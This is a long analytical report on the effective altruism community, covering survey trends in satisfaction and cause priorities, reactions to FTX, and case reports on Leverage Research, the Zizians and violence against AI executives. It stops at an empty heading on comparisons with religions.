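The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which 2,078 people chose to take in 2024. There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can draw a random sample or check how closely the respondents resemble the rest. The organisers suspect that less involved people are less likely to take part.

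The average respondent was 32 years old and got involved at about 27. About 69% were men and 75% were white. Fewer than one in ten were undergraduates, down from 17.7% in 2020, so respondents no longer fit the popular picture of a student movement.

The sample has also shrunk. The number of people who answered the question about gender fell 41%, from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The organisers can track many people between surveys through their logins and email addresses. Roughly three-quarters of the people they could track from 2022 were missing from the 2024 data. Some had presumably left the movement, but others may just have been busy when the survey ran.

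The organisers ran no full survey in 2025 and planned the next one for 2026. The results also provide little information about AI safety researchers who were never part of EA.

### Satisfaction and survivor bias

Respondents in 2024 rated their satisfaction with the EA community at 7.11 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The decline is too small to distinguish from chance. Of those asked, 85.9% thought they were likely to still be involved in three years, 9.4% put the odds at about even and 4.7% thought it unlikely.

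The organisers also asked how EA's ideas and community had affected people's mental health, and 36.9% said it had improved, 39.4% said it had stayed about the same and 14.3% said it had got worse. The rest didn't know. People can only guess how they would have felt without the movement, and few other movements ask their members this question, so there is no obvious benchmark. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that EA makes most of its members miserable.

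The averages hide a difference between people who called themselves highly engaged and the rest.

| 2024 survey | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.83 | 7.33 |
| Mental health better because of EA | 32.9% | 39.9% |
| Mental health about the same | 47.5% | 33.5% |
| Mental health worse because of EA | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| Share of EA's resources they would give to long-term causes | 29.7% | 38.9% |
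| Share they would give to helping people in the near term | 45.8% | 29.6% |

Highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged members to say that EA had helped them, and twice as likely to say that it had harmed them. The two effects cancel out, so the average mental health score was almost the same in both groups. This is roughly what one would expect if a movement supplies somebody's job, friends and sense of purpose, because a good or bad year at work then affects the rest of their life.

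All these figures come from people who were still around to answer, which can make a movement look healthier than it is. Suppose 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7, and the 20 unhappiest, who average 4, leave. The remaining 80 average 7.75, although nobody has become happier. Even if each of them then became half a point less satisfied, the average would be 7.25, and a survey would still show an improvement.

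Members who got involved before 2010 reported an average satisfaction of 6.25, while those who arrived in 2024 averaged 7.55. Survivor bias should raise the average most among the longest-standing members, because the unhappy ones have had the most time to leave, so the gap suggests that people become less satisfied as the years pass. However, the first recruits may always have been harder to please, and there are few of them in the sample.

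Participant counts are a useful check on satisfaction surveys because they fall when people leave, however happy the remaining members are. Participation in most of the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, while average satisfaction barely changed. Li and colleagues report that participation grew by 20% to 25% in every tier in 2025. Attendance rose from 2,294 to 2,943 at EA Global conferences and more than doubled at virtual events.

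The growth was uneven. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who both read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. The number who viewed at least three pages of the movement's website rose by far the most, from 31,000 to about 40,200. Newcomers in 2025 also offset people who left in 2023, so the rise doesn't show that disillusioned members came back. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) sets a goal of another 10% to 15% growth in 2026.

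### After the collapse of FTX

FTX failed while the 2022 survey was still open, so that year's average satisfaction score of 7.16 combines answers from before and after the collapse. People who answered afterwards averaged 6.95. Average satisfaction was 6.99 in an extra survey the organisers ran in the weeks after the collapse, and 6.77 in another, which 398 people completed between December 2023 and January 2024.

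The organisers could compare the two sets of answers directly for a small number of people. These people's satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 points in the year after the collapse, though the estimate is rough because there were so few of them. They had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 just after the collapse, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. Someone relying on memory could therefore believe that satisfaction had risen when, according to the earlier ratings, it had fallen. The organisers suggest that people were instead remembering a low point some weeks after the collapse, when more details had come out.

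In the second extra survey, 304 people gave reasons why they or others might be dissatisfied with the community. The reason most often named as very important was how the movement chose between causes (22%), followed by its leadership (20%), problems of diversity and fairness (19%) and scandals of all kinds (18%). Only 13% named FTX itself as very important, but it may also have made people more willing to voice older complaints. The organisers noticed that before FTX, members tended to assume that the main organisations knew what they were doing.

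More respondents said they had become less involved over the past year (39%) than more involved (29%). About 41% agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership", although the wording may have made people more likely to agree. Only 4.3% had stopped all work on EA projects and 2.5% had stopped donating to them, but people who had done both would have been the least likely to fill in another survey about EA.

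The organisers recruited some people by emailing earlier respondents who had agreed to hear about further surveys, and most of the others through a post on the EA Forum. The email group was more satisfied, so a change in the proportions of the two groups could change the average satisfaction score by itself. The difference between 6.77 in this survey and 7.11 in the full 2024 survey is therefore weak evidence that satisfaction changed.

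### How priorities moved towards AI

In the 2015 survey, global health and poverty had a clear lead over other causes. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* shows it still in first place, with climate change second and AI risk third. By 2024 climate change had dropped close to the bottom and AI risk had drawn level with global health. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more respondents gave the highest rating to AI risk (35%) than to global health (30%).

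AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the organisers started asking about them. But members still support several causes. In 2024, respondents who were asked to divide up EA's resources gave an average of about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes and 24% to animals.

Ordinary members also differ from their leaders over spending. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and one of its follow-ups, compares members' ideal budgets with the movement's estimated spending in 2019 and with what people at a leaders' meeting that year wanted. Members wanted to spend less on global health than the movement did, but more than the leaders wanted.

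Ballan calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities. Ballan compared it only with age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year a person joined, so a trait the organisers didn't measure, such as a background in programming, could matter more. Highly engaged members gave higher ratings to AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement itself, while less engaged members gave higher ratings to climate change and global poverty. In an earlier survey, Moss and Schmiess similarly found that support for long-term causes rose with engagement.

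This pattern may partly reflect how people serve each cause. People who worry about AI look for jobs working on their cause more often than people who worry about malaria do, and the survey's description of its highest level of engagement includes working at an organisation aligned with EA. In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged members worked full time on a cause they considered important, compared with 11.7% of the less engaged, who were more likely to rely on giving money. A person who cares about AI may therefore count as more engaged than an equally devoted person who cares about malaria.

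### Persuasion, departures and conformity

Members' priorities could have shifted because people changed their minds, because those who disagreed left or never joined, or because people went along with what they thought everyone else believed. Gleiberman couldn't separate persuasion from departures by reading forum posts, but the surveys provide somewhat more evidence on this.

In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. So nearly a quarter of all respondents (57% of 42%) had given up poverty as their main cause. The rate among everyone who ever joined is probably lower, because people who stuck with poverty but lost interest in the movement would not have taken the survey.

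The philosophical argument for longtermism doesn't seem to explain the recent part of the shift. Agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the priority members gave to AI risk kept rising. A simpler explanation is that AI improved. Someone could have become alarmed by using ChatGPT in 2023, without adopting a new theory of ethics or being persuaded by a friend.

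There is also evidence for departures. In 2022, people who favoured long-term causes were more satisfied with the community and more likely to expect to stay, and both links held after the organisers adjusted for engagement. If people act on these expectations, the movement's priorities will shift even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 members put poverty first, 40 put AI first, and 30 of the poverty group leave. AI's share then rises from 40% to 57%. By 2024, however, supporters of work on AI risk and supporters of global health differed little in whether they expected to stay, though the people most inclined to leave over the movement's priorities may already have gone.

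An academic who doesn't work on AI but still wants to do good with evidence and reason commented on a March 2026 essay by Reardon, who has worked as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. The academic said that conferences now mostly mean talking to people who can't help with non-AI projects or who look down on them. Another reader objected that money for other causes was growing, and pointed out that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to its $100 million for GiveWell for 2026. Both can be right, because people can keep giving to GiveWell after they stop coming to conferences, which would leave the conferences to people who work on AI.

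In *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay*, a researcher who once studied value drift recalls that a couple of members worried that the movement's own values might drift. The researcher found this odd at the time, but thought the worry reasonable after watching EA for six more years.

Conformity is the hardest explanation to test, because someone who has given in to social pressure may sincerely say they were convinced. The best evidence comes from *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Its EA survey covered about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards long-term causes was positive, and 35% disagreed. Only 25% thought these causes should be the movement's main focus, and 45% disagreed. When asked to predict the others' answers, respondents greatly overestimated support for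 both views.

Doubters in a group like this may keep quiet because each wrongly thinks they are alone in doubting, and their silence gives other doubters the same impression. But these members hadn't adopted the view they attributed to everyone else, which suggests that conformity affects what members say in public more than what they privately believe.

A researcher from the EA Survey disputed the claim that active members are lukewarm about long-term causes. In the EA Survey's larger samples, which included more than 500 people working at EA organisations, the most involved members ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The smaller survey also asked how "promising" each cause was. Respondents can call every cause promising, but they have to choose between causes when asked about resources. This is a good objection to the claim about priorities but a weaker one to the finding that members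 misjudged each other, because they were predicting answers to the same questions they had answered themselves.

The organisers have tracked individual respondents to separate changes in how people describe their politics from departures. The share who called themselves left-wing fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suspected that leftists had quit over the scandals. Of the left-wing respondents of 2022, 77% were missing from the 2024 survey, only slightly more than the 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Of the left-wing respondents who returned, 27% called themselves centre-left. The fall therefore came largely from people describing themselves differently. The same comparison for supporters of work on poverty and on AI would show how many respondents each group had lost, but not whether those who switched were persuaded or gave in.

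Until somebody does this, the most direct evidence is for persuasion, since so many people report having switched. Departures probably added to the shift, but nobody knows by how much.

### The spread of "EA-adjacent"

In the December 2023 survey, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. This was by far the most common change in behaviour, and it fits the prediction from Whitehouse's work that loosely attached members would drop the name after a scandal. The 2024 survey suggests some lasting discomfort. When asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, 53% of respondents chose an answer above the midpoint of the scale, and the rest were neutral or uncomfortable.

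Many of these people call themselves "EA-adjacent". By April 2023 the phrase was familiar enough to be the subject of an April Fools' post. *It's the EA Adjacent Forum now* announced that the forum's staff were "not really comfortable calling ourselves 'EAs.'"

The usual explanation is the collapse of FTX. Reardon argues that it shamed effective altruists into retreat, that they greatly overestimated how much the public blamed them, and that they damaged their own reputation by refusing to answer their critics. A related argument is that the reaction resembled trauma. Members had watched a student club grow into a movement with billions of dollars behind it, then lost much of that money and their most famous supporter within days. They imagined everyone was thinking about their guilt, when most people had barely heard of effective altruism.

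Other members offer explanations that don't depend on FTX, and some object to the movement's direction. One person who had followed Giving What We Can since its Facebook group had a few hundred members wrote in 2025 that FTX had nothing to do with their loss of interest. They said EA had become a movement about imminent superhuman AI, a prediction they rejected.

Distrust of leaders is another reason. Some members felt betrayed by reports that leaders had received warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried. Another member had dropped the label before FTX failed, unhappy with how leaders responded to a complaint about racism in rationalist circles. When someone replied that the complaint rested on factual errors, this person answered that feeling betrayed can explain why people leave, whether or not the facts support the feeling. That is correct, but leaders who want such people back would need to know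 whether the facts support it.

Still others follow the investor Paul Graham's advice to keep your identity small, because people find it hard to think clearly about anything that has become part of who they are. A label can also make a speaker less credible. Listeners discount a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win, and they may do the same with an effective altruist's view of a charity. Some people in Britain who worked on EA causes were already avoiding the name before 2020, so the practice predates the scandal. People also find it hard to know their own motives. One member listed worries about status, jobs and persuading people, and admitted that it was easy to choose the most flattering explanation.

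The December 2023 survey helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. People who had stopped working on EA projects or attending events were mostly dissatisfied with the community, while people who had only stopped using the name reported all levels of satisfaction. Distrust or disagreement can't easily explain why satisfied members would avoid the label, but concern for their reputation can. FTX is a plausible cause for them, at least. The survey is little help in understanding the angriest people, who probably didn't take it.

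### Anthropic and the people who kept the name

The argument over the label became heated in 2025, when *Wired* asked people at Anthropic about their ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

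Members responded by listing ties to the movement. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Some members called the answers dishonest, and one said they made it harder to trust the company to be truthful when more was at stake.

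An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotations gave a misleading picture of the company, but also that the critics were uncharitable, because a journalist looking for damaging remarks can make almost anyone look bad. Others suggested there was a substantive reason for keeping a distance, since many effective altruists still argue about whether anyone should try to build very powerful AI, and Anthropic is building it. Some of the company's fiercest critics also come from EA.

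The two sides were partly talking about different things. Signing a pledge in the movement's early years shows agreement at the time, and a marriage or a seat on a trust shows a connection, but none of these proves that somebody identifies with the movement today. Amodei's statement that she doesn't may therefore be true. Members found it much harder to accept the suggestion that she knew little about the movement. Several thought she could have avoided the quarrel by saying that she had been involved, still liked some of the ideas and saw Anthropic's work as separate.

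Some members reacted by publicly keeping the name. One wrote that FTX was a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good. Others argued that those who had benefited from the movement's money, training and contacts owed it some public loyalty. If everyone with a good reputation drops the label, the people who keep it look worse, which is a free-rider problem of the kind Iannaccone describes.

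The Centre has encouraged people to use the EA label again. It says that morale is much better than in 2023 and 2024 and that members are more willing to speak up for EA in public. These claims are based mostly on the impressions of its own staff, whose job includes improving the movement's image.

Shanil Wijesinghe's claim that EA is "values-based" and "not identity-based" fits the Centre for Effective Altruism's official policy fairly well. *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* says that the staff who choose applicants for the Centre's conferences consider how well applicants understand and apply EA's principles, and can accept people who work on unusual causes. Many of the 31% who dropped the name could pass that test. On a purely values-based view, neither they nor the movement lost anything important when they dropped it.

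That view doesn't easily explain the anger at Anthropic's staff. Collins expected people to react this way when somebody slights a group's symbols, and the name "effective altruism" seems to have become such a symbol. The Centre for Effective Altruism also describes a job candidate who had avoided anything that would put EA on her résumé. She applied after reading the Centre's 2025 April Fools' post, which made fun of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" and left her embarrassed at having hidden the connection.

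## Case reports of scandal, coercion and violence

People who avoid the EA label often have FTX in mind, and critics who think effective altruism or AI safety is dangerous usually cite a few other cases as well. A jury convicted FTX's founder, but in the other cases the evidence is mostly former members' accounts and criminal charges that may not hold up. In each case it helps to ask what the people involved believed, how much a group pressured them, what else might explain their behaviour, and how the wider movement responded.

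### FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried

Customers deposited money with FTX to trade cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and secretly let it use those deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court heard arguments in his case in November 2025.

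Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to take a well-paid job and give the money away. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by how much good they do. She said he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that framework. Ellison had a plea deal, which gave her a reason to help the prosecution, but Bankman-Fried's own public statements also suggest an unusual attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he said that, with some caveats, he would take it repeatedly.

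Each round of this bet gains 2% on average, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. The average stays high only because a player who wins all ten rounds ends up with 1,024 worlds. Many effective altruists think this shows what is wrong with simply maximising an average.

It is hard to tell how far Bankman-Fried acted on any of this. Shortly after the collapse, he told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. There is also little sign that a group pushed him into fraud, since he was the boss. Pressure on his staff is easier to imagine. Several senior employees shared his ideals and lived with him in an apartment in the Bahamas, and some later pleaded guilty. But FTX also had a great deal of money and very weak financial controls, and people with no interest in charity have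 committed fraud under the same conditions.

MacAskill condemned the fraud within days, and the staff of FTX's charitable fund resigned. However, *TIME* reported in March 2023 that some of the people who left Alameda after a dispute in 2018 had warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried, complaining of dishonesty and recklessness. These warnings came before FTX was founded in 2019, so they could not have covered the theft of its deposits.

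### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011, and it later helped organise some of EA's early conferences. Former members have accused it of causing serious psychological harm. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), which gives the fullest explanation of how such groups go wrong. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients. They probably spoke more openly to Brennan than they would have to a stranger, but they are not a neutral sample, and no court has tested what they said.

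Leverage's researchers were trying to build a complete theory of psychology. They drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs were connected, and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Belief reporting could do damage by itself. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, and then break up with them.

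When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. According to Brennan, the word began as a metaphor, but many researchers came to believe in occult powers. Eventually even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about magic, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

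No single person seems to have been in control of what happened at Leverage. Trainers put colleagues through "debugging" sessions that could last six hours, and some of the trainers were having panic attacks from their own sessions. Members lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and help with their mail. Much of this began as a way to save money or look after people in distress, but some members felt helpless in the outside world after they left. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who were struggling, or hurting others, between groups.

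Other rationalists disapproved of Leverage, which may have made things worse. Its members found themselves apologising for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer and had fewer outsiders to talk to. Leverage broke up its old organisation in 2019.

### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small circle around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz who had been on the edge of the rationalist community. Authorities have linked the circle to six deaths. In November 2022 a member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, the group's landlord in California. On New Year's Eve that year, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 Lind, the main witness to the earlier attack, was killed. Three days later another member and a border patrol agent, David Maland, died in a shootout in Vermont.

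| Person | Main accusations | Response or stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Having guns as a fugitive; obstructing the investigation into the Zajko deaths; trespassing, gun and drug offences | Not charged with any of the killings; denies that the group is a cult |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents; providing the gun that killed Maland; trespassing, gun and drug offences | Denies killing her parents; charged with their murder in June 2026 |
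| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | Charged in Maryland |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murdering Lind | Charged in 2025 |

ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports the newest murder charge, against Zajko. Prosecutors think she did not act alone. She has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged* (2026).

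Youngblut's case has moved slowly. In July, Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* that the defence was questioning the accuracy of police accounts of the shootout. In late September, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, complained about delays in sharing evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

In March 2026, LaSota's lawyer in her federal gun case told the court that she might not be mentally fit for trial. He said that she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. Newsday reports that LaSota objected and reminded the judge that the same lawyer had earlier vouched for her competence. The judge ordered an evaluation. In November, LaSota was set to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland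 federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

Some of what the courts have heard about the group came from journalists. Fenton reported in an earlier article that LaSota's lawyer cited press descriptions of her writings as "grandiose delusions". Prosecutors defended a search of the group's trucks partly by arguing that officers had seen media reports suggesting its members were dangerous. Anyone who cites the court filings as independent evidence about the group may be counting the same press reports twice.

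Brennan is confident that the violence followed from the group's beliefs, above all from an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice. According to this version, someone under threat should always escalate. The policy can deter threats, because nobody gains anything by threatening a person who is known never to give in. But it only protects people whose opponents know about it, and a police officer at a traffic stop would not know that the driver follows it.

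There is little evidence about group pressure because the group has no former members who can describe it from the inside. Acquaintances noticed that recruits cut off their friends and disappeared from the internet. Members also tried to put half of the brain to sleep at a time, which may have impaired their judgement. Snyder, however, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Money may have mattered too, since Lind had been trying to evict his tenants over unpaid rent.

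In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others during a protest at a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Members of the rationalist community publicly warned about her long before the deaths of 2025. The warnings helped people know whom to avoid, but could do little for those who had already cut off their friends.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

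Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to an article in Transformer later that month. The article does not report a conviction.

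Moreno-Gama had written online about death, destiny and the existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The messages, fewer than two a month over about two years, suggest that he was interested in PauseAI but don't show that anyone there encouraged him. Too little is known about the rest of his life to say how large a part his fear of AI played.

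PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others who followed AI closely also quickly condemned it. Strangers on social media were often delighted, and one asked where to contribute to the bail fund. Transformer quotes only a few such comments, so they can't show how common the feeling was, but they suggest that someone looking for applause for attacking an AI executive would have found it more easily outside the movement.

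Police said two other people fired shots at Altman's house within 48 hours. Officers arrested them, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

Some people with equally grim expectations have protested without hurting anyone else. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the March 2026 protest in San Francisco, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and stopped after about a week because of his health. He wanted the head of DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did the same. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

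A hunger strike is zeal by almost any definition, because the striker puts a cause above one of the strongest human needs. It is also close to the strongest evidence of sincerity a protester can give without breaking the law. Both men seem to have made their own decision to fast, and they did it in public, where friends, reporters and doctors could see how they were doing. Their situation was therefore very different from that of someone who has disappeared into a small group.

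Stop AI, a separate group that Reichstadter co-founded, uses civil disobedience. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office and let police arrest them, and several were awaiting trial in late 2025. That November the group announced that it had expelled another co-founder. It said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to money and that he had renounced non-violence. Stop AI told the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI temporarily locked down its offices. These were allegations by his former colleagues, but the case shows how an organised group can notice that someone is becoming dangerous and raise the alarm. Users of a public chat room with thousands of members are unlikely to know a stranger well enough to do the same.

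### Brennan's explanation

Brennan begins with the people the rationalist community attracts. Yudkowsky's early blog posts, known as the Sequences, seem to promise that readers can learn to think much better and then help decide the future of humanity, which appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, short of money or estranged from their families, and transgender people were especially common among them. People in these circumstances are easier to mistreat and often have nowhere else to go.

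Brennan also blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and the other is "agency", or pursuing goals even when this means breaking rules. Most people are protected from bad philosophy because they don't act on it. Rationalists also distrust conventional experts. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

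Fear of AI adds pressure, because someone who believes that humanity may soon die out, and who lacks the skills to help, may try anything to become more useful. Brennan thinks this leads some people into endless discussions of their own psychology. The fear can also make an unpleasant situation feel heroic. One interviewee said the group responded to a gunfight with the police as if it were an argument about who washed the dishes, because everything had come to seem equally momentous.

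When Brennan asked interviewees about their daily lives, people from harmful groups recalled, for example, tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of disloyalty. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house, had learned to drive, found programming jobs and played games. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they do things that can visibly fail, such as writing software, and go wrong when they mostly analyse each other.

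Leverage fits Brennan's explanation well. Its research groups had the same parent organisation and shared many ideas, but those with practical projects, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, fared much better than those that held ten-hour debugging sessions. This is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison. But steadier people may have chosen the practical projects, and Brennan based the explanation partly on Leverage, so Leverage can't be an independent test of it.

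Benton House is a useful test of the rest of the theory. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalists. In the mornings he told himself the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. So neither a desperate situation nor an enormous sense of mission is enough to ruin somebody.

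FTX is harder to reconcile with Brennan's advice. Bankman-Fried ran a business with millions of customers, not a secluded group that discussed people's feelings, and he could see from financial markets every day whether he was winning. That didn't keep him honest, because an outside measure of success does little good when someone can improve it by stealing. Brennan's warning about consequentialism, the view that only results make an action right or wrong, fits him much better, if Ellison's testimony is accurate.

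In the Zizian case, Snyder's lack of contact with LaSota supports Brennan's view that beliefs matter more than coercion, but it also means that isolation within a group can't easily explain what he allegedly did. One interviewee thought the Zizians didn't follow the usual pattern of inward-looking groups, though Brennan was inclined to disagree. The attack on Altman's home fits Brennan's theory even less well, since no small group seems to have been involved. Brennan explains well how a shared house or workplace can become miserable, but murder and arson are rarer and probably need further explanation.

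### Why these cases cannot give a rate of harm

Journalists and critics chose these cases because they ended badly, and newspapers rarely cover group houses where nothing goes wrong. The cases can help explain how such harm happens, but they can't show how often it happens, just as a list of plane crashes can't show how often planes crash because it leaves out the flights that landed.

Estimating a rate of killings requires deciding how many people belong to the movement. There is no count of rationalists, so this estimate uses the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2025 figures as a substitute. Of the six deaths linked to the Zizians, four (Lind, Zajko's parents and Maland) were alleged killings by people in the group. If all four allegations are true, the killers count as members, and members committed no other killings between 2022 and 2026, then the annual rate for 2,700 members is 4 / (2,700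 × 5), or about 30 killings per 100,000 people.

Harms other than killing matter too, so the table also includes a hypothetical figure of 150 people who have at some time belonged to a small group that harmed its members.

| Who counts as a member | Members | Killings per 100,000 members a year | Share who were ever in a harmful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in jobs that the Centre rates as high-impact | 2,700 | 30 | 5.6% |
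| People the Centre calls actively involved | 10,000 | 8 | 1.5% |
| People the Centre says are exploring EA | 58,000 | 1.4 | 0.3% |

The murder rate in the United States in 2024 was about 5 per 100,000. The movement's rate is about six times that under the narrow definition and less than a third of it under the broad one, although every row counts the same killings. The last column also overstates the shares, because it divides everyone who was ever in a harmful group by the membership in a single year, and many more people have passed through the movement since it began.

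A critic could reasonably object that well-educated people commit few murders, so a movement full of them should have a murder rate well below the national average. A defender could say that LaSota's circle had broken with the rationalists before anyone died, so members of the movement committed none of the killings.

Chance also makes the rate of such violence hard to estimate. The accused in the four killings all had some connection to the same small circle, so it is more sensible to treat the killings as one event than as four independent ones. If such events happen at random, one in five years is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 every five years.

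One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their troubles make better stories. Abuse and bad workplaces are common everywhere, but they rarely involve beliefs about demons, as some rationalist cases did. To test this, researchers would need to select group houses and small organisations inside and outside the movement without knowing how they had turned out, then compare how often harm occurred in each group.

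### Reforms and their critics

When FTX failed, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were both part of one charity, Effective Ventures. The charity hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX, and the firm found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. It also began turning its projects into independent organisations, so that one board would no longer be responsible for so much of the movement.

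Critics thought the investigation addressed too easy a question. Hardly anyone had accused the charity's staff of knowing that customers' money was missing, but people wanted to know why leaders who had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's character kept treating him as a hero. In April 2024 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why the movement had still not carried out a proper post-mortem. The movement's defenders point out that professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts were fooled too. This is a fair excuse for missing the fraud, but not all of those investors had heard from former colleagues that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

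The Centre also has a community health team, which takes confidential complaints and can keep people out of its conferences. Some members doubt that an organisation whose job is to promote the movement can impartially judge complaints against the movement's prominent people. The team has less power over private houses and independent groups, where much of the harm at issue took place.

Brennan's proposals rely on persuasion. Brennan advises individuals to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the movement, and distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, especially those that end in hurting somebody. Brennan wants the community to stay in touch with people in troubled groups without attacking the group, to be honest about how few newcomers will get jobs in AI safety, and to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things people shouldn't do even when they have a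 very good argument for them. This is sensible advice, but those who most need it may be unable to take it. Someone whose landlord, employer and therapist are all the same organisation can't separate them without finding a new home and a new job.

AI safety organisations have also begun to police what their own people say. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after making him its head of public engagement. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI companies' labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. According to Transformer, he regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

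Some critics argue that condemning violence isn't enough while the movement keeps telling people that a few companies may kill everyone, because a listener who believes this can conclude on their own that violence is justified. The Transformer article takes the risk of violence seriously but recommends more organising, because campaigns give frightened people something lawful to do. It also notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. This is somewhat reassuring, but climate campaigners mostly describe a disaster that unfolds over generations, while some AI campaigners expect human extinction within a few years and name the people they hold responsible.

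## Comparisons with religions and cults

A group whose members expect the world to end within a few years, and change their lives because of it, reminds many people of a religion. Some critics go further and call effective altruism a cult. The two claims are separate, because people can hold a belief that resembles a religious one without anyone pressuring them, and a group can dominate its members while believing something ordinary, such as that a sales scheme will make them rich.

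### The case for the comparison

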